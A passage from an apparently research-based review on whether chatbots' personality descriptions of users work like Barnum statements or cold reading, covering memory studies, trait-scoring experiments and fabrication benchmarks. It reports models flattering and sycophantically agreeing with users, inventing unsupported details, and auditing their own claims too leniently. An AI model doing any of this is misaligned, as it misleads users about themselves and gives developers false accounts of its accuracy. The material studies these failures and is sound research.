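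Some of the 0.66-point gap between sources could come from the style of the opening text. The astrology text opened with the Moon approaching "the stoic Saturn", while the AI text described a system that turns "your clicks, likes, and digital whispers" into a map of future choices. Participants had also just spent ten rounds making investment decisions on a computer, which gave the AI an obvious source of evidence. Because everyone saw all three labels, participants could compare the sources directly and may have rated astrology lower to avoid seeming credulous. Seeing almost the same prediction three times could also have made some of them suspicious.

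No group received a truly personal prediction either, although the researchers could have written one from the choices recorded in the game. Such a prediction might have scored 6.5, making the 5.10 look like a modest baseline, but if it had also scored 5.10, participants' ratings would have been useless for telling real analysis from a fixed text.

The texts also differ from what a user gets by asking a chatbot about their personality. They covered only investing, and part of each was a forecast that participants could not check. No live model wrote anything in response to a participant. The researchers did not measure how many people the statements were true of, so it isn't clear that these were generic descriptions in Forer's sense. For example, most people may consider themselves rational investors, but most of them cannot beat the median return.

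### Identical reports and a random mood meter

*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) came closer to Forer's original procedure. At the start of each of its four online experiments, participants answered dummy personality questions and received a vaguely worded report that was supposedly personal but identical for everyone. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, or 71% of the way up. The report was only meant to make a fictitious algorithm credible, so the experiments did not compare it with another text or label. Participants also rated the algorithm rather than the report, which is closer to Forer's question about the questionnaire than to his question about the sketch.

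The experiments mainly tested whether people would act on the algorithm's advice. In the first, 441 participants saw photographs of eight invented politicians. For one group, four of the photographs had a badge marking the politician as more than 90% compatible with the participant, and this group was more willing to vote for those four by about half a standard deviation. A group that saw no badges showed no such preference. When the photographs were of possible dates instead, the badge made no significant difference in either of two experiments. People who accept an algorithm's account of their personality therefore don't necessarily follow its recommendations. Since everyone had read the report, these experiments can't show whether reading it made the badge more persuasive.

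In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) replaced the fixed text with random output. They asked 12 people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. As the participants typed, a gauge called the E-meter appeared to show how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that gradually moved it up or down. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7 ("slightly accurate"), and nearly twice as many participants called the meter accurate as inaccurate.

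Several participants tested the meter by typing emotional words and watching how it responded, but this did not reliably expose it. One saw it rise after "father" and "trust" and inferred that it associated family and trust with good things. Another excused a poor reading with "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as if the meter could detect how they really felt beneath what they had written. Springer and colleagues attribute the ratings to confirmation bias and the authority of anything presented as AI.

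Luck probably helped the meter seem accurate too. It could only drift towards positive or negative, so about half of the participants would have seen it move in the direction that suited their writing, and they would have been right to call that reading accurate. There were also only 12 participants, and four of them were acquaintances of the researchers and tried successive versions while the design was still changing. Springer and colleagues write that they had already built accurate models for predicting mood from journal entries, but they did not give any participants a meter that used one. The experiment is still a useful warning that letting users try a system before rating it won't help them judge its accuracy if they explain away its misses.

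### AI and human labels on the same text

Neither experiment included a human author for comparison. *L'effet Barnum* (Danis, 1980), a master's thesis from Quebec, compared a computer with a human. Forty-four psychology students took a fake personality test and a week later received one of two general descriptions, favourable or unfavourable. Half took the test at a computer terminal and received a printout supposedly prepared by the computer. The others used pencil and paper and received a handwritten description, supposedly by the experimenter.

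The source had no significant effect on students' ratings, contrary to Danis's prediction that they would accept the computer's descriptions more readily. The prediction that this would be especially true of unfavourable descriptions also failed. Favourable descriptions averaged 6.49 on a nine-point scale and unfavourable ones 4.83, while the published analysis of variance implies a difference of about 0.07 points between computer and human. With so few students, the study could have missed a true difference of half a point in either direction. The handwriting and the way students took the test also differed between the computer and human conditions, and these differences could have offset an effect of the label.

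Recent experiments have compared AI and human labels on other kinds of feedback. *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* describes one in which participants read identical feedback about a mistake at work, attributed to a human, an AI or both. They reacted less favourably when told that the feedback came entirely from an AI. The label accounted for 24% of the variation in how psychologically distant they felt and 8% of the variation in their emotional response. The experiment measured nine outcomes, including motivation, commitment and relationship with the supervisor, but not whether participants thought the feedback was accurate.

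People may also expect less of AI feedback without doing any worse when they receive it. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, 349 people rated the credibility of an online therapy before it was trialled. The average rating was 35.0 with human feedback and 30.0 with AI feedback, and 74% found human feedback more credible. Yet symptoms after treatment were similar regardless of which source participants had or believed they had. This resembles Rutledge's older finding that students had much more confidence in a psychologist than in a computer but rated their personality descriptions about the same.

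An AI label therefore does not necessarily raise accuracy ratings. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, AI was rated higher than astrology but no higher than a personality test, and there was no comparison with a human expert. The label's effect may also depend on what people hear about the particular system. Lee describes an experiment in which participants who believed that an AI had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

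### Fortune-telling posts from China

Outside the laboratory, people ask chatbots for readings based on almost no evidence about their character. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* analyses 1,045 posts from the social media platforms RedNote and Weibo. Most of the prompts that users shared gave the model background such as birth details, often for use with a traditional system like Bazi, which reads a person's fate from their time of birth. The researchers classed 60.77% of the posts as positive about chatbot fortune-telling, 16.84% as neutral and 6.32% as negative. They suggest that the Barnum effect, confirmation bias and people's wish to believe help explain these reactions.

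Positive posts outnumber negative ones nearly ten to one, but the ratio among all users could be very different. If equal numbers of users were pleased and disappointed with their readings, but the pleased ones were ten times as likely to post, there would still be ten positive posts for each negative one. The collection method may have added to the imbalance. On RedNote, which supplied 859 of the posts, the researchers took the top 200 results for each combination of search words. Posts in the full collection averaged 620 likes, so the collection probably over-represents stories that other people enjoyed.

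Positive posts don't necessarily claim that a reading was accurate either, since the category includes jokes about AI putting human fortune-tellers out of work. Romance and careers were the most common topics, so many posts concern predictions about events more than descriptions of character. The researchers also interviewed 20 users and found that they used the readings more for emotional support than for accurate prediction. Among the posts that discussed the practice in general, 44.78% raised concerns about reliability or safety, including the worry that AI tells people what they want to hear.

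The posts are good evidence that chatbot readings impress some people, but not of how often this happens or whether the same users would have been equally impressed by a reading for someone else's birth date.

### The missing comparison

A limited search of research databases and the web found no study that compared users' ratings of a deployed chatbot's description of them with ratings of a generic description given the same label and format. It also found no recent experiment that tested an identical personality description under both AI and human labels. Such studies may exist, but without them nobody can say how much of a chatbot's accuracy rating a generic description would also have received.

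Psychologists made the first of these comparisons decades ago with personality questionnaires, and people often rated the generic profiles as more accurate than their real ones. Danis describes a 1972 experiment by O'Dell in which 145 people received a profile based on their own answers along with one or two generic ones. They rated a generic profile as the most accurate. Merrens and Richards also found a preference for generic text in two experiments from 1970. A chatbot with months of someone's conversations has much more information than a 1972 questionnaire provided, so it might do better, but only if it uses that information in its description.

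## What chatbots write when asked to describe a user

A chatbot can only write something specific about a user if it has information about them. The language model behind it gets that information only from the text it receives for each reply, which consists of the current conversation and whatever the company's software adds. It fills any gaps with what it learned in training about people in general.

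### What the model has to work with

According to Willison's *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024), ChatGPT in October 2024 could draw on only the current conversation, short notes saved from earlier ones, and any custom instructions in the user's settings. Someone who had used it for a year might get a description based on five notes.

ChatGPT can now draw on much more information about its users. In April 2025 it became able to refer to all of a user's past chats, though at first only for paying users (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*). A background process called "dreaming" compiles memories from those chats. By OpenAI's own figures, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 (Neowin, *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*).

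*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from people who had donated their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) puts the share at 95% among 7,051 memory updates. About half of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied contained psychological information, mostly about what users wanted. One example recorded a fear of failure over big career decisions.

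Most of these memories reflect what users typed. The headline figure of 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories, but common words will often match by chance. Dash and colleagues got better evidence by using GPT-4o as a judge. It rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weak cases, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

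A chatbot's description of a long-standing user can therefore draw on a lot of real information. Generic answers are most likely for new users and those who have turned memory off. OpenAI shows its end-of-year recap only to accounts with a minimum level of activity, but anyone can ask a chatbot to describe them after a single message.

### Praise based on a few notes

In 2024, Willison tried a popular prompt that asked ChatGPT to tell him one thing about himself that he might not know. He usually kept the memory feature off, so ChatGPT had only a handful of notes about him. These covered his programming in Python on a Mac, his talks and consulting, a test version of a website he was setting up, and several open-source projects of his.

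ChatGPT replied that he consistently combined efficiency with creativity and seemed to have a natural ability to make "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful" tools. The reply was not entirely generic, because it mentioned two of his projects. But the notes contained no evidence of whether his tools were robust or resourceful, and the same praise would suit almost any programmer if the project names were changed.

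The reply added that he might not fully recognize this quality in himself. The prompt had invited that remark, but the remark also makes the description hard to reject, because a user's failure to see the quality in himself is consistent with what ChatGPT told him.

Eden (2023), in *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?*, quotes a similar description, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot called the journalist Martin Bryant knowledgeable and influential and credited him with "a sense of humor and imagination". ChatGPT's recap of 2025 also credited the Android Authority writer with humour and imagination. These are only anecdotes, but we would expect this resemblance if chatbots default to a stock set of agreeable traits.

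Both chatbots worded their replies tentatively, writing that the person "seems" or that "you seem" to have some quality. But ChatGPT's reply to Willison opened with "Based on our interactions", which presents the description as specific to the reader. The same information raised ratings in Snyder's horoscope experiment, and a chatbot can supply it along with the description.

### Do models see everyone in a good light?

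Researchers can test for flattery more systematically by asking a model to score people's traits and comparing its scores with their questionnaire results. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, did this with 155 Czech participants, who each wrote a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored each letter on the Big Five traits, using four versions of the prompt. They concluded that the model had a "positivity bias" on all five traits, meaning it tended to score people as extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and open.

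ChatGPT rated participants higher than they rated themselves on some traits but not others. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated their own extraversion at 2.19 on average, while ChatGPT's averages ranged from 2.65 to 2.90. For agreeableness, its averages were within about 0.1 points of the participants' own. For openness, three of the four prompts produced lower scores than participants gave themselves.

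The evidence that ChatGPT tends not to give people unflattering scores is clearer. Of the 168 letters by people who described themselves as introverted, ChatGPT scored between 0 and 13 as introverted, depending on the prompt, while two human raters scored 57 and 32 that way. Of the 200 letters by highly neurotic people, ChatGPT recognized between 11 and 62, while the human raters recognized 120 and 81.

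ChatGPT did much better with the letters of highly agreeable people, identifying 84% to 91% of them. But a rater who called everyone agreeable would have identified all of them, and Meehl's blanket assertion beat a real test in the same way. ChatGPT's extraversion scores also varied much less than people's own scores, with a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.70 compared with 1.03. Giving nearly everyone a similar favourable score is like giving them all the same generic description.

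Newer results are more mixed. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), which includes results for GPT-5.4, reports that models overestimated conscientiousness and underestimated neuroticism, openness and agreeableness. The researchers suggest that training makes models favour socially desirable answers. This could explain the errors on conscientiousness and neuroticism, but not those on openness and agreeableness, since people generally like to be thought open and agreeable. The models misjudged agreeableness partly because they had difficulty distinguishing whether players cooperated in the game out of kindness, calculation or caution.

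*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) also found a "positive bias" when prompts were more detailed, meaning that models too often predicted that a trait was present. This is different from flattery, because the trait can be an undesirable one such as neuroticism.

The scores in these studies were meant for researchers to read. A model may be more flattering when it addresses the person it is describing, so the scores don't establish how flattering a chatbot's written descriptions are.

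### Invented details

*The Personalization Mirage* measures how much models make up about users they know little about. The researchers created 150 fictional users with 15 attributes each and told the model three facts about each user. One user, for example, worked as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, had just been rock climbing and owned a cat that had knocked over a cup of coffee. The researchers instructed the model to be "specific and personalized" and then gave it one of six requests.

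A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then split each response into individual claims about the user and gave each claim one of four labels:

- **Grounded:** the claim restates something the user revealed, such as that they enjoy rock climbing.
- **Reasonable:** the claim goes one common-sense step further, such as that someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype:** the claim relies on the user's job or group, such as that a software engineer's home is modern and functional.
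- **Fabricated:** the claim has no basis in the facts, such as that the climber is looking for a partner who shares their passion for adventure.

The "unsupported" category combines stereotyped and fabricated claims. The table gives the percentage of the 143,616 claims across 12 models that received each label.

| Request | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
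| Describe my home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write me a letter of recommendation | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses me most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write my dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose me a birthday present | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

Some of these requests practically require invention. Three facts about someone's job and hobbies aren't enough to describe their home, and a convincing letter of recommendation has to mention achievements. The judge still counted such claims as unsupported, so the rates are upper limits on how much a model invents when the request doesn't require it. None of the requests asked directly for a personality description. The question about stress comes closest, and about 40% of the claims in those answers were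 unsupported.

Many of the invented details were also generic. Models described the home as having "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants", which would fit many homes. Users who check a description are most likely to accept details like these.

When the researchers instead asked models to list what they could infer and explain their reasoning, the models mostly kept to the evidence, and the judge found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of their claims.

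### Why a model's own audit misleads

As a possible remedy, the researchers asked each model to check its own response using the same four labels. The table compares the percentage of claims that the judge found unsupported with the percentage that each model found unsupported in its own response.

| Model | Judge | Model's own audit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 45.4 | 40.8 |
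| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 35.1 | 43.2 |

Qwen3-8B labeled the fewest of its own claims as unsupported, although it had the most unsupported claims. Across all 12 models, those that labeled fewer claims as unsupported tended to have more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The researchers suggest that some models label their own claims more leniently than others, so a low self-reported figure may reflect only lenient labeling.

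The pattern is weaker than the correlation suggests. The correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini the correlation is only about −0.33. The audits also divided responses into claims differently from the judge. For example, GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its own responses, while the judge found 12. It is safe to conclude that developers can't use these self-reports to choose the model that invents least, but not that the self-reports reliably rank models in the wrong order.

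A model's audit is more useful for comparing its own responses with one another. In most models, responses with a higher self-reported rate also tended to have a higher rate according to the judge. The judge and a human annotator agreed about whether a claim was supported for 95% of 400 claims, though there was only one annotator.

Invented details can also get into a model's memory. In a small trial with two fictional users, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. But the trial's memory form had sections for personality traits and predictions, and the model's instructions were to keep old entries unless the user contradicted them. Dash and colleagues studied memories saved by the real ChatGPT product and found that most reflect what users said, so their result is the better guide to ChatGPT.

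### Agreeing with users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. In a personality description, it could mean repeating a user's opinion of themselves whether or not the evidence supports it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, includes a related failure in which the chatbot accepts a memory of the user that it never stored.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether knowing more about users makes models more sycophantic. They wrote 3,298 messages, each from the point of view of a particular fictional user and designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. Some concerned facts or moral questions, while others concerned users' beliefs about themselves or the quality of their work. Fourteen models answered each message under several conditions:

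- In the baseline condition, the model saw only the message.
- In the matched condition, the model's instructions also included a one-paragraph profile of the user who had supposedly written it.
- In the mismatched condition, the profile described a different user, chosen to be as unlike the first as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity.

The matched profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The mismatched profile raised it by 0.35 points, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.77, so it may have had no effect. Every model agreed more often when given a matched profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

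Models agreed more only when the profile in their instructions fit the person asking. Personalization therefore isn't necessarily a sign of insight, because a model can use accurate information about a user to work out what they would like to hear. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from the most receptive users.

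The experiment measured models' agreement with users' claims and did not test personality descriptions. It is reasonable to expect the same tendency in those descriptions, especially when users have already said what they think of themselves, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Are chatbots cold readers?

Eden suggested in 2023 that the Forer effect might explain some of AI's recent success, and critics have since developed the idea into a comparison with cold reading. A cold reader, a supposed psychic, makes statements that are likely to be true of people of the client's age or background, and the client finds the personal meaning in them. The reader follows up on whatever gets a reaction, and the client remembers the statements that fit and leaves convinced.

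In the best version of the argument, no one has to intend to deceive users. A language model produces text that plausibly follows from what the user has typed, so it will tend to write what is usually true of people who type such things. Companies then train it on human ratings. Raters can't check whether a reply about a stranger is accurate, so they reward replies that *sound* accurate and personal. Over many rounds of training, this could select for the same statements that psychics use, much as an honest astrologer might learn from grateful clients which readings people like. Enthusiastic users then excuse the chatbot's mistakes as early problems with a new technology.

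People can deliberately build cold reading into a machine. Siskind, Nichols and Gomez (2024), in *Would you be impressed*, wrote a script for a small robot called Haru using ten principles borrowed from magicians. Following one of these, "playing the odds", Haru asked users which country they came from but had replies for only the four most likely answers, and otherwise changed the subject. Evaluators reported more emotional connection with this version than with an ordinary conversation. On questions meant to measure what individual principles contributed, the two conversations differed significantly for five of the nine principles measured. According to the cold-reading argument, however, chatbots learn the technique by themselves, whereas people wrote Haru's lines.

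There is evidence that models fill gaps in what they know about a person by guessing, much as a psychic guesses from a client's clothes. When models are given three facts about someone, around 42% of what they write about that person is unsupported by those facts, and about a quarter of the unsupported claims are stereotypes.

They don't support the idea that chatbots offer *only* such guesses. In the same study, 26% of claims restated what the user had revealed and about a third were reasonable inferences, even with so little to go on. ChatGPT's memories are mostly faithful to users' conversations. And if models simply produced text that suited everybody, it should have made little difference whose profile they received. (Whether they can also infer traits that users never mention is a separate question, which depends on comparing their scores with established tests.)

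The claim about training has only modest support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings to see whether people preferred the more validating of two responses. In the collection with the largest difference, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest difference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These were ordinary chatbot responses, so raters might still have a stronger preference for flattering descriptions of people.

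Personality descriptions are weak evidence for some critics' claim that the intelligence of chatbots is an illusion created by cold reading. A chatbot can be very capable at other work and still pad its description of a user it has little information about.

### Scoring a description

An evaluator can measure how vague and flattering a description is before any user rates it. The evaluator first divides the description into statements, keeping two-sided statements whole.

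To score vagueness, the evaluator asks a group of people who have never used the chatbot whether each statement is true of them. The share who say yes is an estimate of the statement's base rate, which the evaluator converts to bits of information as before. To score favourability, another group rates how flattering each statement would be to an unnamed person, for instance from −3 (very unflattering) to +3 (very flattering). Neither group should think the statements were written about them, since that would add a label effect to the scores.

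Here is an invented sentence in two versions, with invented scores:

| Version | Sentence | Base rate | Information | Favourability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "You like to plan ahead, but you can also be spontaneous." | 85% | 0.23 bits | +1.5 |
| Specific | "You plan holidays hour by hour, but at noon you rarely know what you'll have for dinner." | 4% | 4.6 bits | 0 |

Both versions describe someone who is organized in some ways and not in others. More people in a random group of readers would probably agree with the generic one, but the specific one is about 20 times as informative if it is true. The evaluator should also look for the message or memory that supports the specific version, because a low base rate doesn't show that it is true or that the chatbot had any basis for writing it.

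The result also depends on whom the evaluator asks. Most adults don't write software, so praise for robust and resourceful tools would look highly specific if the evaluator asked the general public. But nearly everyone with several open-source projects might accept it. The fairest group to ask is therefore people who share the obvious facts the chatbot already had about the user.

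## How much chatbots can infer, and what user ratings add

Users may also rate a chatbot's description highly because the chatbot has learned something true about them. People reveal a lot about their character when they talk, and language models can turn some of it into trait scores that agree with established questionnaires. The level of agreement depends heavily on what people talk about, and even when it is good overall, the scores can still be far off for any one person.

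### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

Convergent validity is how closely a chatbot's trait scores agree with an established measure of the same traits, such as a personality questionnaire. Researchers usually express it as a correlation across many people. A correlation of 0 means the chatbot's scores don't help predict the questionnaire scores, and a correlation of 1 means they predict them perfectly. Several of the better results for chatbots are around 0.4.

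That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but it means less for an individual than most people would guess. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, suggests dividing people into equal thirds (low, medium and high) on each of two measures and counting how often the thirds match. Suppose a chatbot's extraversion scores correlate 0.4 with a questionnaire's, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the chatbot places a user in the top third, the user's questionnaire score has a 50% chance of being in the top third, a 32% chance of being in the middle third and an 18% chance of being in the bottom third. A random guess would be right 33% of the time. If the chatbot places the user in the middle third, the chance that the questionnaire score is also in the middle third is only 36%.

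The table applies the same method to other correlations. The last three rows use Mõttus's typical figures for how well a questionnaire score agrees with other sources.

| Other source of the score | Correlation | High scorers who are also high on the other source | High scorers who are low on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak inference from text | 0.12 | 38% | 29% |
| A moderately good inference from text | 0.40 | 50% | 18% |
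| Someone who knows the person well | 0.50 | 55% | 14% |
| Another questionnaire for the same trait | 0.70 | 66% | 7% |
| The same questionnaire two weeks later | 0.90 | 80% | 1% |

A chatbot with a correlation of 0.4 is almost as accurate as a friend. But a profile covers five traits, and the chatbot places a user in the correct third for 2.3 of them on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing. If its mistakes on different traits are independent, it gets all five right for about one user in 50.

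An honest description based on a correlation of 0.4 would also have to be cautious. When the chatbot's score is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of the questionnaire score is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The typical error around that estimate is √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 1.0 for someone we know nothing about. The weaker the evidence, the closer the best estimate is to the average person, and the more generic the description becomes.

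### How much depends on what people talk about

Chatbots infer much more about people when they ask people about themselves. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality From Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot running GPT-4 and then complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not why. The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions and afterwards had GPT-4 score each transcript.

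| Instruction to the chatbot | Mean correlation with the questionnaire | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get to know the user and secretly rate their Big Five traits | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 |
| Get to know the user, as if meeting them for the first time | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 |

The helpful assistant is the closest of the three to an ordinary chatbot, and at 0.117 its scores were little better than guesses. These figures come from a 2023 model and a single short conversation, so they are out of date. The gap in scores between the instructions will probably outlast the figures. The same model scored all the transcripts, so the gap came mainly from what the chatbot had led people to type.

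Participants also rated the conversation on six qualities, including how natural, pleasant and engaging it was. Peters and colleagues found no systematic difference in these ratings between the chatbot that was secretly assessing people and the one that was only getting to know them, although the assessor's correlation was twice as high. Participants never saw a description of themselves, so these aren't accuracy ratings. But their enjoyment of a conversation was evidently a poor guide to how much the chatbot could infer from it.

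More text doesn't necessarily help if the text isn't revealing. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* covers the Facebook activity of 1,214 people. GPT-4o's extraversion scores correlated with self-reports at 0.18 for posts from the year before people completed a questionnaire, 0.21 for posts from the year before that, and 0.22 when the researchers averaged the two sets of scores. Including Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores in the average raised the correlation only to 0.23.

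People seem to reveal more when they speak freely about their lives. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used recordings of more than 160 people who either voiced whatever was on their minds or kept a daily video diary. They gave each person's words to seven commercial models and had the models answer personality questions as that person would. The agreement between the models' scores and people's self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, such as the agreement between self-reports and ratings by others. The average of all the models agreed best with the self-reports, presumably because the models' individual errors partly cancelled out. A user who asks only one chatbot for a description doesn't get the benefit of averaging.

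The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is valuable evidence because a personality questionnaire only records how people see themselves. The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind*, goes further and claims that AI can judge people as well as those closest to them, or better. But it acknowledges that the researchers did not test AI against friends or family. They compared it with published benchmarks, which come from other people and other methods.

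Some of the agreement in diary studies may reflect how people felt at the time. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated symptoms of psychological problems instead of the Big Five. Their ratings correlated 0.42 on average with people's daily self-ratings, but only 0.28 with a questionnaire they had completed at the start. The correlations were strongest between matching kinds of symptoms, which matters because a model that rated cheerful people well on everything could agree with several scales without telling one trait from another.

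None of this material much resembles a practical request to a chatbot, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) also reports that chatbots can identify personality traits in texts, but the texts were self-descriptions, in which people try to convey what they are like.

### Real chat histories

For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels on each personality trait. It did better than chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, chats about relationships and personal reflection raised its accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, it was correct 48% of the time.

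Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model's highest accuracy was 61% and that it did better with longer histories. It was most accurate on agreeableness and emotional stability, and less accurate on conscientiousness. The 61% is hard to interpret without knowing how many users were at each trait level. If the three levels had equal numbers of users, 61% would correspond to a correlation above 0.7, which is hard to believe because two personality questionnaires usually correlate less strongly than that. If half of the users were at the middle level, a program that rated everyone as average would be 50% accurate.

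The result shows that chat histories contain some information about personality, but not that ChatGPT uses it when a user asks for a description. RoBERTa had an advantage because Cögendez and colleagues trained it on other users' questionnaire scores. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that models without such training agreed least with self-reports. But current chatbots understand text far better than RoBERTa, so they may well infer more from the same chats.

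### Equal ratings for different profiles

Matšenas and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, measured convergent validity and collected users' accuracy ratings. They hoped for 100 participants but got 33, mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology. Each participant had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each Big Five trait. For example, the chatbot asked about an important task the participant had to finish that week to assess conscientiousness, and about a recent mistake to assess neuroticism. A separate model then scored the five traits from each participant's 20 transcripts.

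Participants next completed a standard 50-item questionnaire. They rated the accuracy of each trait score from both methods, then saw the two profiles on one chart and chose which method was more accurate overall. They were therefore judging numbers with short explanations rather than the flowing description a chatbot usually writes.

| Trait | Correlation between methods | p-value, difference in average scores | p-value, difference in accuracy ratings |
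|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.485 | 0.586 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.441 | 0.686 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.297 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.745 |

The correlations average 0.46, almost the same as in the secret-assessment condition of Peters and colleagues. They are very imprecise because the sample had only 33 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion, so the order of the traits may be due to chance. The correlations are still evidence that the chatbot picked up differences between people, because a single profile given to everyone could not have produced any correlation.

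The accuracy ratings are much weaker evidence. They averaged about 4 out of 5 for every trait under both methods, and participants on average judged the two methods equally accurate. But nobody rated a generic profile or another participant's, so any plausible profile might have scored about 4. In Poškus's experiment, a description that placed everyone near the average got the same median rating as people's real results. The Tartu scoring model was also instructed to give a score of 50 to 70 out of 120 when it lacked evidence, which would make a profile more generic. It can't have done this for everyone, because its openness and extraversion scores varied more widely than the questionnaire's.

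The two methods' scores also correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, which would put roughly half of the participants in different thirds on any given trait. At least one method must be wrong about where those people stand relative to others, yet participants' ratings averaged about 4 for both. Perhaps participants couldn't tell, or perhaps some preferred one profile and some the other, and the differences cancelled out. Ratings of the chatbot's scores were more spread out, especially for conscientiousness and extraversion, which suggests that some participants did notice a poor fit. A better analysis would check whether people gave lower ratings when their chatbot score was further from their questionnaire score.

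Matšenas and colleagues also did not establish that the ratings were equal. They found no significant difference, but a study of 33 people can easily miss one. If the gap between a participant's two ratings has a standard deviation of one point, the study would miss a true average gap of a quarter of a point about seven times in ten. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and then rule out anything larger. Under the same assumption, even identical averages would have left a 90% confidence interval (the usual one for equivalence tests) from about −0.3 to 0.3, too wide to rule out a gap of a quarter of a point.

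They made the same mistake with the trait scores, calling three of the five "statistically equivalent" because the averages did not differ significantly. They concede that the result for conscientiousness may reflect the small sample. But a larger sample wouldn't fix the problem, because equal averages don't show agreement about individuals. A model that gave every participant the questionnaire's average score would pass this test, even though its scores would contain no information about how participants differ. Extraversion failed the test even though it had the highest correlation.

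Another problem is that everyone talked to the chatbot before answering the questionnaire. Someone who has just described how they handled a mistake may answer questions about worrying differently, which could make the two methods agree more. When participants gave their ratings, they also knew how much they had told both systems about themselves, and Snyder's horoscope experiment suggests that this knowledge alone can raise accuracy ratings.

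### Four combinations of validity and ratings

Users can give a chatbot's descriptions high or low ratings whether or not the descriptions are valid. An evaluator has to measure the validity of the text that users read, because a model might estimate someone's traits well and still write a generic description. The evaluator can do this by asking strangers to estimate each user's traits from the description alone, then correlating their estimates with the users' questionnaire scores.

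| | High user ratings | Low user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| High validity | Estimates follow the questionnaire, and ratings are usually highest where the two agree most | Estimates follow the questionnaire, but users with unwelcome results give low ratings |
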